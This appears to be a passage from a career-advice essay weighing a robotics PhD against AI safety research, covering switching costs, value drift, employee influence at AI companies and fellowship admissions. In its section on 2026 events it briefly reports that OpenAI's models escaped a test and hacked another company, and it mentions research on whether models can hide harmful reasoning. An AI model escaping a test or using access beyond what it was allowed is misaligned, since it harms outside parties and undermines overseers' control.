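Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, describes software engineers' work for safety teams, such as building frameworks for networks too large for one chip or tidying a codebase so that colleagues can run experiments faster. Demand for such engineering has probably grown since. Shah and Farquhar (2026), in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, write that Google DeepMind's safety team now focuses more on "landing things in production", which means making a method work inside a product that many people use.

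Neither PhD is a reliable way to learn machine-learning engineering. Rogers-Smith calls academia a generally poor place to learn it, because other students usually aren't excellent engineers and supervisors seldom invest in teaching it. Robotics students write a lot of code, but much of it makes sensors and motors respond on time. Writing that code teaches good discipline, but it has little in common with training one model on hundreds of chips.

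Irpan valued robotics for training research taste, which Rogers-Smith defines as the ability to judge whether a question is worth pursuing. A method has to work on the real machine, so people soon lose interest in problems that matter only on an artificial benchmark. Suspicion of such problems is useful in safety too. Shah and Farquhar say one of their team's successes was helping to move the field away from the belief that a model's written reasoning is often unfaithful. The team had asked the more practical question of whether a model could carry out a difficult harmful task without reasoning about it openly.

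Safety researchers also ask questions about AI systems that don't exist yet, and they can't test those answers against the real world. 80,000 Hours says that people in the field strongly disagree about what will work, and that whatever project a newcomer chooses, someone will think it useless. Five years of robot experiments do little to prepare a student to judge such disputes.

### What stays behind

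Most hardware skills are of no use in a team that studies language models. Neither is control theory learned for one platform, since the equations of motion for one robot arm, and the settings that stop it from shaking, apply only to that arm. If hardware takes two working days in five, a five-year robotics PhD includes about three years of practice that carries over. The supervision would have to be good enough for the student to learn as much in those three years as in five years in the safety group. A student who works entirely in simulation has much less to make up.

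Contacts also carry over poorly. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a community that trains and funds its own newcomers and self-publishes much of its work. Jacob Hilton, who runs the Alignment Research Center, explains in the article that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write. A student with a strong record at robotics conferences may therefore be unknown to the people who hire for safety. Irpan avoided most of this problem by changing teams inside one company, and he had known people in the safety community since about 2015, whereas a graduate of the robotics group would have to persuade people they had never met.

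Robotics also teaches students little about alignment, though many safety jobs don't require much knowledge of it. Rogers-Smith distinguishes research leads, who choose and direct projects, from research contributors, who carry them out. Contributors to experimental work need only moderate knowledge of alignment, and 80,000 Hours says some engineering roles need hardly any. Leads need strong knowledge and views of their own. Rogers-Smith suggests testing an interest in theory by reading about one topic for 50 hours and then spending 50 hours trying to say something new about it, which a robotics student could do over a summer.

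### Other people who moved

Lilian Weng also moved from robotics to safety, at OpenAI. She worked on the robot hand that solved a Rubik's cube, then led applied research on language models, and after the release of GPT-4 in 2023 brought the company's safety work together in one team. She says the team had more than 80 people when she left in November 2024. Soon afterward she helped found Thinking Machines Lab, which develops general AI models. Her career suggests that work on language models can help a robotics researcher move into safety, though it also shows that such a move may not last long.

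Daniel Ziegler joined OpenAI's safety team without finishing a doctorate. He told 80,000 Hours in a 2018 interview that he had left a machine-learning PhD at Stanford and prepared for OpenAI's interviews for about six weeks. In 2019, he was first author of an early paper on fine-tuning language models with human preferences. He had already won a place at Stanford, so his six weeks of preparation are not a guide for most applicants.

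Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research and thought current strategies would be enough, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. The article disagrees with him, but it also reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. A student could learn every skill a safety team asks for and later decide that the work is no longer needed, so general machine-learning skills offer some insurance.

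Geoffrey Irving recounts in *Reflections on AISI* that he left DeepMind to become a research director at the UK AI Security Institute and liked it better than any previous job. He is leaving the institute for family reasons, to start a nonprofit alignment organisation in the San Francisco Bay Area. Safety jobs are concentrated in a few places, mainly the Bay Area and London, so a student who can't live in either will have fewer chances to use their training.

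These people were all unusually able, and people are more likely to write about a move that worked. A student can't learn from these cases how many robotics graduates applied to safety teams and gave up.

### What changing topic costs

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the economist Kyle Myers estimated how much money it takes to get scientists to change topics. He studied biomedical researchers who could apply for US National Institutes of Health grants reserved for particular subjects, and compared those subjects with what the researchers already worked on. Even a small change of direction required a substantial amount of money, which Myers took to mean that switching costs in science are large.

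The scientists he studied had laboratories, staff and reputations to protect, and a new graduate has none of these. His method also measures how reluctant people are to move, not how badly they do afterwards.

Hill and colleagues studied something closer to the second question in *The pivot penalty in research* (*Nature*, 2025). They measured the size of a pivot by how little the journals cited in a paper overlapped with those its author had cited before. Across millions of papers, the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had. This penalty has grown over five decades and holds at different career stages, so being young may not protect the student from it. It also appeared when outside events such as the COVID-19 pandemic pushed scientists into new subjects, which makes it harder to attribute the penalty to weaker researchers moving more.

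By this measure, how far robot learning is from safety depends on the student's thesis. A student who trains policies in simulation cites much the same machine-learning conferences as safety researchers, so the pivot would be small, but one who designs controllers cites robotics and control journals and would pivot much further. Hill and colleagues measured impact mainly through citations, which are weak evidence of whether a paper makes AI safer. Their result is still a reason to doubt that spending five years in a distant specialty has no disadvantage, and it supports Irpan's colleague more than Irpan allowed.

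### Learning first

*Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers* advises students to learn first and contribute later. At first, they should be in "consume" mode more than "produce" mode. They may still write papers, but mainly to fill gaps in their own understanding, which Critch considers enough justification. They should start to weigh the social impact of their results only once they know enough to produce safety research that others would find insightful.

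Critch keeps the steps apart because he has seen people blur them. He describes researchers worried about climate change who study the roots of an arbitrary tree species and, if pressed, say it might help somehow. He contrasts them with scientists who have estimated their own chance of soon finding a bacterium that could safely remove carbon dioxide from the air. A robotics student who follows Critch would ask what they learned from a paper on grippers about, say, how a learned reward goes wrong, and would not call the paper itself safety research. If they had learned nothing of that kind, they would have a reason to change topic.

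A commenter objected that the line between capabilities and safety is less clear than Critch assumes. Making machine learning work with less data looks like capabilities research, but a system that has to learn human values from examples would need it, because collecting those examples is slow and competitors would be tempted to cut corners. The commenter wanted researchers to look for capabilities that safe systems need and dangerous ones don't. This is a fair point about the field, but it gives beginners the excuse that worries Critch, since nearly any project might indirectly help with safety.

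Expert 1 in the 80,000 Hours survey thinks that when someone junior takes a technical job at an AI company, the skills they gain probably do more good than their contribution to capabilities does harm, even on views that regard capabilities work as quite harmful. The expert suggests asking about the company's safety teams, or steering an ordinary role towards safety projects, which also makes what people learn more relevant. The expert advises against jobs such as fundraising or publicising impressive results, which speed up a company a great deal and teach little that a safety team can use. The expert also recommends spending part of one's career elsewhere, because in a comfortable job with regular promotions it is easy never to get around to safety.

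No figures support the claim, but it is easy to believe for robot learning. If a PhD brings AGI forward by minutes, as the earlier estimate suggested, a small lasting gain in skill outweighs that harm, provided the student does move to safety. But a safety PhD builds skill too, so the case for robotics is weaker than it appears. The robotics group may offer no net advantage once hardware, contacts and the change of topic are counted against it.

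### The case for and against a PhD

The vast majority of research leads have a PhD, according to 80,000 Hours. When Rogers-Smith wrote his guide, DeepMind required one for research scientists, whom it expected to lead projects, but not for research engineers. He thinks PhDs teach research skills that are hard to learn elsewhere, above all how to set one's own agenda and carry it out. Selection must also explain part of the pattern, because doctoral programmes admit people who were already promising and some employers reserve the senior title for people with PhDs. In April 2022 Rogers-Smith could name ten people without PhDs who worked as research leads and clearly deserved funding, though he added that several of them might do much better work in five years if they took the degree.

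The tests that employers and admissions committees have described give a student something more definite to aim at.

| Goal | Rough test |
|---|---|
| Research engineer, Google DeepMind | Reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours |
| Engineer, Anthropic | Write a complex feature or fix a serious bug in a major machine-learning library in a few weeks |
| Engineer, Redwood Research | Write a transformer, the standard language-model network, in PyTorch |
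| Theorist, Alignment Research Center | Show creativity on open problems, experience with proofs or algorithms, broad mathematics, and long thought about alignment |
| Top-20 machine-learning PhD | Publish a first-author workshop paper and a roughly third-author paper at a major conference |

Passing one of the first three tests was meant to earn an interview or a conversation, not a job. The Anthropic test describes someone who could contribute in the first week, and Rogers-Smith warns readers not to use it to judge whether they could become such a person. The tests date from about 2021 to 2023, and AI assistants can now write a good part of the code, so passing proves less than it did. Even so, a robot-learning student who has reproduced an RL algorithm and found out why it fails on a new task has practised what DeepMind asked for. The student with the three offers has presumably met the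 publication bar or come close to it.

A former AI safety PhD student in Germany argues against doing a PhD. Doctoral projects run for months or years before anyone learns whether they worked, and a supervisor may know little about the topic and have time for only one meeting a week. A company team hears about urgent problems as they arise and can put a solution to use, while most academic papers change nothing. The former student also argues that researchers don't need a PhD, since the heads of interpretability at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degrees.

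The same writer grants that a PhD gives people the freedom to develop research taste by having ideas, seeing them fail and having better ones, which a job under a manager may not allow. The writer also accepts that a PhD place can be easier to get than a job at a safety organisation. One reader, who promotes a British doctoral programme, replied that a PhD is the easiest source of funding for someone who wants to do research, and that students can join fellowships and training along the way.

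Both sides therefore agree that a student needs practice at choosing questions and an experienced person who corrects their mistakes quickly. Rogers-Smith suggests comparing real offers on that basis. If an engineering or research job would provide better mentoring than the PhD, he would probably take the job. The former student advises those who do start a PhD to set a date for deciding whether to stay, which makes it easier to leave. How much the length of the degree matters depends on how soon AGI arrives.

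### Three kinds of PhD compared

The student could also look for a PhD in general machine learning, which avoids the hardware but is closer to work that speeds up AGI. There seem to be no surveys comparing the three kinds of PhD, so the table describes typical conditions, and a particular group could easily differ.

| | Robotics PhD | General machine-learning PhD | Safety PhD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision | Many experienced supervisors, few of whom can judge a safety question | The widest choice of supervisors, some of whom work on related problems | Fewer experienced supervisors, but direct feedback on safety questions |
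| Freedom of topic | The group's robots and grants narrow it | Often wide, if the supervisor is interested | Wide within safety |
| Computing power | Enough for small simulated controllers, often too little for large robot models | Varies most between groups | Enough for tests and studies of small models, too little to train leading ones |

The safety PhD is most likely to be the weaker option on supervision. 80,000 Hours warns that safety internships can offer more limited mentoring and make it harder to publish, and a new professor's group may have the same problems. For a first research project, Rogers-Smith tells students to choose a topic that interests the supervisor, because that brings the most feedback, and not to worry about whether it helps with alignment. But he thinks a PhD is much better if its research is useful for alignment, and much worse if it ties the student to a topic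 they aren't confident in. Students commonly want to change topic, and a professor whose grant pays for a particular robot can't easily let them.

Students with limited computing power can do many kinds of safety research, because interpretability, benchmarks and attempts to provoke bad behaviour don't require training a leading model. *Consistency Training Is Not Neutral to Alignment* used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and many university groups can work with models at the lower end of that range. An academic who shows that a method works on a small model still has to persuade someone with more chips to try it on a large one. That is easier for a student who knows people at AI companies, which is another reason to choose a supervisor with contacts in safety.

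The robotics offer could be nearly as good as the safety offer if the professor would accept a thesis on learned rewards or on testing agents for rare failures, done mostly in simulation and with a co-supervisor from safety research. The student can ask for this before accepting, though the professor will probably say no if the grant is for a new gripper.

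## Influence and changes of mind among safety-minded people in capabilities research

A student who takes the robotics place might do some good by influencing colleagues, without ever changing field. Expert 8 in the 80,000 Hours survey thinks safety researchers do much of their good by influencing norms in machine learning and the organisations they work for, and less through their research. Expert 8 also expects that people outside safety will have to put the most important safety ideas into practice, which will be easier if some of them already understand the problem.

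Expert 11 sees a different possible benefit, which is greater trust between companies. In this expert's view, the risk depends mainly on whether the first two to five companies to build AI that transforms society can deal with one another and the public in good faith. Companies that trust one another could agree on norms and keep many smaller developers from doing something rash. Expert 11 would accept someone doing capabilities work at a large company if that person, without deceiving anyone, reduced by 1% one company's estimate of the chance that a rival would betray it after reaching such AI first. A contribution a tenth as large might not justify the work. Nobody could measure a change that small, but the threshold indicates how much influence Expert 11 expects, and few junior employees have any effect on how one company sees another. Expert 11 advises people who can't judge whether they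 are improving trust to stay out of capabilities research altogether.

### How a junior roboticist would gain influence

The student would first have to do work good enough that colleagues take their opinions seriously. They could then persuade the group to report how its robots fail, as well as how often they succeed, and later ask the same of papers they review. These habits would spread to work on general AI only if the student or their colleagues took jobs at frontier companies. The student would still have to rise to a position with influence over what the company builds. If each of these four steps had a 50% chance of success, one student in 16 would complete them all.

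Expert 4 would recommend taking a capabilities job to lobby for work on AI risk only if the job is very senior. The expert doesn't explain this, but senior people control budgets and hiring, and their employers can't easily ignore them. Expert 10 is more hopeful about employees in general and calls them part of an organisation's "conscience". But the expert says they should spend at least 95% of their working time doing their jobs well, because criticism counts for more when it comes from a high performer, and that someone who is struggling should leave company strategy alone. 80,000 Hours adds that arguing badly can do harm, because colleagues may conclude that the case for caution is weak.

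### Critch's objection

In *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, Critch says his main fear is that concerned people will feel pressure to pretend, to themselves or to others, that their work is "relevant to safety". Companies and university departments would then fill with people known to care about the problem, and everyone would assume that somebody was dealing with it. He is less afraid that concerned people will speed up AI a little, or that they will fail to change a company's culture and lose heart.

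Critch had seen this among political scientists as well as the climate researchers. Some who worried about nuclear war told themselves they were working on it while they slightly generalised a special case of a voting theorem, and they admitted nobody would ever use the result. Critch is happy for society to pay for such work as long as everyone calls it intellectual freedom. If people count it as preventing nuclear war, they will think a research gap is being filled when it is still open.

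Critch therefore calls "do AI yourself, so you're around to help make it safe" a really bad message to spread. He argues that being near a dangerous technology doesn't make it safer unless the person does technical safety research, but it does reassure other people, who get used to seeing someone concerned nearby. He also blames this attitude for leading people to start AI companies in new places so that they can be near the technology too, which makes the race worse.

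An adviser who tells a thousand students that AI needs concerned people in every job gives each of them a reason to believe in the job they already wanted, and can't check whether that belief is right. Critch tells individuals who are worried about AI and considering a research career that he doesn't want to discourage them from capabilities research, as long as they learn first and contribute later. A student who says "I'm in robotics to learn" makes no claim about safety, so they don't falsely reassure anyone.

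Expert 8's advice is close to the message Critch rejects. The two disagree about whether concerned people change what an organisation does merely by working there. A student who wants to rely on Expert 8's argument could answer part of Critch's objection by choosing a specific change in advance, such as getting the group to publish every hard collision, and checking a year later whether it has happened.

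### What employees achieved in 2026

The events of 2026 offer a partial test. In July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and hacked another company, employees of frontier companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. An early copy had 1,171 signatures, and the number later passed 1,300. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the letter (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*), which was easy to do because it asked for the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

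It is also weak evidence about junior employees. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. The signatories did not all agree. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. John Schulman, now at Thinking Machines Lab, valued the letter for establishing "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. That is close to the benefit Expert 11 hopes for, because each company learned that people at its rivals shared the worry.

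One less senior person, Jasmine Wang, did have influence. She worked on safety at OpenAI and coined the term "pacing", according to a letter that she and two colleagues sent to the company's safety leaders. OpenAI had already fired all three by then, KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports. Mikita Balesni said the company had told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Tomek Korbak said it objected to how he communicated with METR, which had helped investigate the July hack. OpenAI said that the three had repeatedly broken its rules on sensitive information and that it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the three warned that their former colleagues were already more afraid to speak up, which would reduce employees' influence whatever the reason for the firings.

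Jacob Coxon's case is the closest to that of a concerned capabilities researcher. He spent three years on methods for training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and resigned in September, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Barrett (2026) reports in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers had left both companies with warnings in February. This time, however, current employees publicly backed the criticism. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Public attention to AI risk then surged, and several chief executives called for a slowdown (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #81*). On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would follow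 Anthropic in giving outside evaluators more access.

Coxon seems to have had more influence in the week he left than in his three years inside the companies, though outsiders can't see what he achieved there. He also had to work there before his departure could make news. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned soon afterwards. He argued that AI companies should be run like nuclear plants and that new rules would not be enough without a change of culture (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). His departure counts against Expert 8's hope, since his job had put him in a good position to influence that culture.

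The companies' actions since the July letter have been mixed. Nolan reports that both paused some training, partly in response to employees' concerns, while they investigated what their models had done, but that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. In November, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all had new models out (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI #195*). Two weeks later, Mowshowitz noted in *AI #197* that OpenAI was letting in embedded evaluators in at least some form and that Anthropic had taken further steps on its own.

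More than two dozen people told Mills that AI's power was outgrowing human control dangerously fast (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, 2026). Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* reports that some insiders wanted to stop training new models, and some feared that executives would put profit first. Anthropic replied that it might hold back releases even at a cost, and OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases.

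Employees therefore helped bring about public statements, more outside scrutiny and some temporary pauses, though the hacks alone might have led to much of this. Employees did not stop the release of stronger models. The people with influence were executives, safety staff and researchers with inside knowledge. A robotics student at a university has none of their leverage and could not have signed the letter.

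### How a plan to switch fails

Expert 1 has noticed that people at companies doing capabilities work tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and guesses that this largely comes from motivated reasoning and social conformity. Expert 4 describes how this might happen. Someone joins a company to learn, makes friends among AI researchers and comes to admire the systems they build. Eventually the person agrees that the risk is overblown, without having heard any argument for this that would have convinced them at the start.

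Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, gave a different picture in September. Speaking for himself, he said that more senior employees of AI companies tend to be more concerned. Nolan quotes him as saying that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Coxon likewise said that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first". If so, someone who plans to switch can find a reason to stay even if their beliefs don't change. Expert 9 warned against this particular reason in 2022, calling it extremely irresponsible to speed up AI so that the most careful developers get there first.

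Money makes such reasons easier to accept. 80,000 Hours notes that frontier companies pay very well and usually reward people for staying, at least in the first few years, so some employees stay after they think they should leave. Owning shares in a company can also count against someone who later applies for a job with a government or an independent evaluator. Until May 2024, OpenAI made departing employees choose between their equity and the right to criticise the company, and those who signed the agreement could not reveal that it existed. OpenAI dropped the practice after a public outcry, but 80,000 Hours thinks companies could still pressure people who leave.

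A robotics PhD avoids most of this. Stipends are low and rarely come with shares, and the end of the degree forces the student to make a decision, while a permanent employee has no such deadline. The risk comes at graduation, when a robotics company may offer several times the stipend for work the student already does well, while a safety organisation may want the student to do another short fellowship first. Moving to a frontier company in the hope of switching teams there is also risky. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that encouraged applicants for risk-reducing jobs to try out for other roles instead.

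### How often people drop their plans

There seems to be no data on how many people who enter capabilities research planning to switch to safety later actually switch. The closest evidence is about effective altruism, a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money or careers, and which has led many people into AI safety. In *Empirical data on value drift*, one member counted how many of his acquaintances had kept up their commitments and found that about half had drifted within five years. Most of those he spoke to had been very confident that they wouldn't. For many, life changes such as marriage, moving to a new city or starting work after university played a large part, and a PhD student will go through at least one of these.

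Todd (2020), in *More empirical data on value drift*, compared this with several other samples. He counted people as having dropped out if they had both left the community and stopped doing any work that its members consider high-impact.

| Group | People | Years | Share who dropped out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquaintances who gave about half their income, or the equivalent | 16 | 5 | 44% gave less, about 12% left entirely |
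| Acquaintances who gave about a tenth | 22 | 5 | 64% |
| Early team at the Centre for Effective Altruism | 17 | 9 | 18% |
| Everyone at a 2014 weekend retreat | 69 | 6 | 14% |
| Speakers at the retreat | 24 | 6 | 4% |
| People who answered a 2014 community survey | about 1,500 | 4 | 40% |
| People who made the largest career changes on 80,000 Hours' advice | about 27 | about 2 | 0% |

From these, Todd guessed what share of people become less involved over five years: about 10% of those who are highly engaged and have many friends or colleagues in the community, 20% of a wider core of 2,000, and 30% of enthusiasts without such ties. He thought the rate falls with time, perhaps to 50–75% of its earlier level in the second five years.

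The samples are small, and for several of them Todd and his colleagues judged from their own knowledge who was still involved. The survey figure counts anyone who stopped filling in the form as a drop-out. Missing replies also make the drop-out rate uncertain for Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity. According to Wildeford, in *EA Survey 2018*, 1.7% of its members left each year and another 4.7% stopped replying. Over five years, the loss would be 8% if everyone who stopped replying kept their pledge, and 28% if none did. Todd also pointed out that the movement had not yet been through a major scandal. Two years later the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and a court convicted its founder, one of the movement's largest donors, of fraud.

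The student's chance of failing to switch to safety work is probably higher than Todd's rates, because of what he counted. Someone who finishes a robotics PhD, takes a robotics job and gives a tenth of their salary to charity would still count as involved, although their plan to work on safety has failed. But Todd also didn't separate good reasons for leaving from bad ones, and a student who stays in robotics because new evidence has made AI look safer hasn't drifted.

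### What an uncertain switch does to the value of training

In the earlier comparison with a classmate who goes straight into safety, the student had 25 years for safety work and the classmate had 30. That assumed the student was certain to switch. Let p be the probability of switching and g the factor by which the training raises productivity. The student's expected contribution is then 25 × g × p years of safety work, and matching the classmate's 30 requires

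g = 1.2 / p

The classmate may leave safety too, but will usually have done some safety work first. If the classmate has a 20% chance of leaving at the end of the PhD, their expected contribution is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 years, so the student needs only g = 1/p.

| Student's chance of switching | Extra productivity needed if the classmate is certain to stay | Extra productivity needed if the classmate has a 20% chance of leaving |
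|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | none |
| 90% | 33% | 11% |
| 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 60% | 100% | 67% |
| 40% | 200% | 150% |

Suppose the robotics group would make the student 25% more productive, as in the earlier example. With a 90% chance of switching to safety research, the student's expected total is about 28 years, almost two fewer than that of a classmate who is certain to stay in safety. The student would need a 96% chance of switching to match that classmate, or an 80% chance to match one who might leave. Any harm from speeding up AI happens whether or not the student switches, though for robot learning it is small enough to ignore here.

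Few people could honestly claim a 96% chance of carrying out a five-year plan, and those in the first sample who drifted had also felt very confident. Learning first therefore makes sense only if it offers much better training or the plan to switch is unusually firm.

### Precautions

Expert 4 supports taking a capabilities job to build skill only if the person keeps friends who worry about AI risk and keeps reading new work about it. 80,000 Hours gives similar advice and suggests spending some working time with a safety group. Keeping close ties to the community is the precaution with the most evidence, since people with such ties dropped out least in Todd's samples. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because people who are already committed make more friends who share their commitment. For a robotics student, a weekly meeting with a safety group at the same university would take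 little time and would also make it easier to switch to safety research.

Expert 10 and 80,000 Hours both advise people to avoid becoming financially or psychologically unable to leave. For an employee, that means keeping enough savings to cover a job search and not planning their life around shares they don't yet own. Neither cites a study to support this advice, though OpenAI's old exit agreements show that money can keep people quiet. The student can also read the exit terms before signing a contract, when it is still easy to refuse.

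80,000 Hours says employees should constantly ask themselves whether they could still move. A review on a fixed date is harder to put off, and the end of the second year would be a natural time for a PhD student to hold one. There seem to be no studies of whether such reviews work for career plans. The student could make the review more useful by listing now what evidence would justify staying in robotics and giving the list to a friend who works in AI safety. If the student later wants to stay for a reason that isn't on the list, the friend can ask where that reason came from.

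### Refusing the work, or keeping it private

Expert 3 thinks concerned people would have more influence if they all refused to work on capabilities until there is a better plan for alignment, and that each one who takes such a job weakens that message. Expert 5 would also refuse, but advises people who still want a job in AI to look for a company that doesn't push the limits of the technology or draw newcomers into the field, and ideally one that clearly states its research will always be closed. They should also make sure their colleagues won't mind giving up the prestige of publishing. Expert 5 regards secrecy about capabilities as cooperation with everyone else and openness as a betrayal. That secrecy applies to more than papers, since impressive demonstrations and visible profits also attract competitors.

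A collective refusal could have a large effect. Suppose a fifth of capabilities researchers are concerned about AI risk and all of that fifth leave. With the crowding estimate used earlier (λ = 3/4), research output falls by about 15%. If half of progress would come from larger computers anyway, AI advances about 8% more slowly, so ten years of progress takes about ten months longer. If those who left joined safety research, they would make that field several times larger.

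The usual reply is that if worried people refuse to do capabilities research, only unworried people will be left doing it. They might learn to ignore safety researchers, and none of them would raise the alarm as AGI came close. The events of 2026 partly support this reply, since Coxon could speak from experience only because he had done the work. But Hubinger and Marks, who backed him from inside, both work on safety, so people like them would still be there if worried researchers refused capabilities work. Planning to resign later is also a poor reason to join a company, and is the kind of rationalisation Critch warns about.

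A single refusal has none of these effects. If the student turns down the robotics place, the next applicant takes it and nobody outside the department hears about the refusal. The student can give the refusal a little more influence by explaining the reason to the professor, or by coordinating with others who have similar offers. It will still be a weak signal, because few people regard most robotics theses as a step towards AGI.

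Keeping a result private is more practical, because the student can train wherever the training is best and withhold only the rare finding that would make large models much cheaper to train. The supervisor and any coauthors would have to agree, and the student might lose a thesis chapter, so it is better to raise the possibility before joining the group. Withholding safety results would do harm, because companies can't adopt methods they haven't seen, and researchers learn a great deal from watching others use their work. The three people OpenAI fired urged the company to keep supporting open discussion between its own safety researchers and those outside. A student can follow Expert 5's advice on methods that make AI more capable and still publish everything they learn about how systems fail.

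## Getting into safety research and making room for more people

A student can move into safety research only if someone offers them a place. In summer 2026, 2,203 people applied to MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), one of the field's best-known research fellowships, and 126 received offers. Yet safety organisations say they can't find enough of the people they need. The reasons for this mismatch affect both the student's chances and how much good they could do by helping other people into the field.

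### Courses, fellowships and first jobs

Many people start with a course they can take alongside a degree, or with a bootcamp such as ARENA, which teaches machine-learning engineering full time for a few weeks. EA Crux Project's *Field Building Analysis* reports that 37% of people from a 2022 course by BlueDot, a training organisation, work full time in AI safety. But the figure is second-hand, from a compiled wiki, and some of those people may already have been on their way into the field.

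Some mentored fellowships pay a stipend and computing costs. The terms in the table come from MATS, Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* and Anthropic, each describing its own programme. The stipend for Anthropic's Fellows programme comes instead from a University of Chicago listing for students, *Anthropic Fellows Program*.

| Programme | Length | Stipend | Computing budget |
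|---|---|---|---|
| MATS, summer 2026 | 12 weeks | $15,000, plus housing and meals | $12,000 |
| Anthropic Fellows | 4 months | $3,850 a week | about $15,000 a month |
| Pivotal | 9 weeks | £6,000–8,000, plus £2,000 for accommodation | £2,500 or more |

Many fellows stay longer than the table shows. Pivotal says about 70% of recent fellows continued on funded extensions of up to six months. In its advertisement for autumn 2026, MATS said over 80% of fellows receive an extension of 6 to 12 months, which pays $7,680 a month. MATS's *Autumn 2026* says only that roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for an extension got one. If a quarter of fellows didn't apply, for example, about 60% of all fellows would have received one.

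Permanent jobs at companies pay much better than a PhD. 80,000 Hours uses the 2020 median for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area, $222,000 a year, as a rough guide to pay in technical safety, and guesses that universities pay less. The figure is old, and it includes experienced engineers, so a first job would probably pay less.

### How programmes choose

MATS's unsigned analysis *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows where the summer 2026 applicants dropped out. A language model screened out about 10% of them. MATS then used a language model to score the remaining 1,991 on research, technical and soft skills, and 804 went on to apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189, of whom 126 got offers and 63 went on a waiting list. Applicants could choose several tracks. Of those who chose empirical research, 6.4% received an offer, compared with 5.2% for theory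 and 2.2% for computing infrastructure.

In a companion analysis, MATS (2026) checked whether applications predict how highly mentors later rate the fellows. In three cohorts, applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. A timed programming test predicted who got in but not who did well afterwards. These results suggest that a candidate can learn little from a rejection. They don't prove that the test is useless, because only people who got in have ratings, and most of them had done well on it. People who apply again do better than first-time applicants, mainly because more of them get through the early stages. A reference from someone at an AI safety organisation helps more than any other kind.

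Failed applications take up a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) recorded spending 22 hours on a MATS application that reached a work test but ended without an offer, including 13 hours on questions from individual mentors and four on the general form. If unsuccessful applicants in summer 2026 spent four hours each when they didn't reach the mentor stage and 22 when they did, together they would have spent about 20,500 hours, or ten years of full-time work. Later applications take each person less time, since yeedrag found that other fellowships ask similar questions and that most of the MATS answers could be reused.

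Pivotal has an even lower acceptance rate. Its article *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?* estimates the rate at about 3.5% and argues that people put too much weight on such numbers because their own chances may be higher. That is true for someone with published experiments and a good reference, like the student with the three offers, but the average applicant's chance is by definition the acceptance rate.

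### Where fellows end up

MATS says about 80% of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and about 10% have helped found start-ups in the field. Anthropic says more than 200 people have gone through its programme since early 2025, over 65% published work from it, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined Anthropic to work full time on safety. Anthropic chose the people it hired twice, first as fellows and then as employees, so the 35% figure shows how useful the programme is to Anthropic as a trial period, but not what the same people would have done without it.

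The widest count is Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which covers 647 people from nine technical and governance fellowships. Clay found that around 80% were still working in AI safety. When several readers were surprised that the share was so high, Clay replied that the judgements had been quick and made without a formal definition of working in AI safety. The data also leave out anyone who doesn't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn, and people who failed to find work in the field have less reason to mention it.

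About 11% of the people in Clay's data did another fellowship afterwards. The share was 7% for MATS and 20% for ERA, a fellowship in Cambridge. Clay thought this was inefficient, while a commenter found it natural that some people need six months of funded time to change careers and others need three. A student who accepts a three-month fellowship should plan for the possibility that the next offer will also be temporary.

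Changing careers can also fail completely. *An AI safety career switch postmortem* is a first-person account of a failed attempt by an Oxford philosophy graduate who became a software developer. It advises readers to look for a good survey of people who have tried instead of relying on one story, but no such survey seems to exist. Programmes survey the people they accepted, so the far larger group they turned away hardly appears in any of these figures.

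### Too few mentors

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they need. They said many talented juniors want to join, but there are too few senior researchers to supervise them. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few people well, so even an organisation with money to spend may hold back from hiring.

Suppose supervising a new hire takes 20% of a senior researcher's time. If the hire produces 40% as much as a senior researcher, the team gains 20% of a senior researcher's output. If the hire produces only 10% as much, the team loses 10% and also pays a salary. The employer can't easily tell from a CV which kind of hire an applicant would be, so it waits for someone who needs little supervision.

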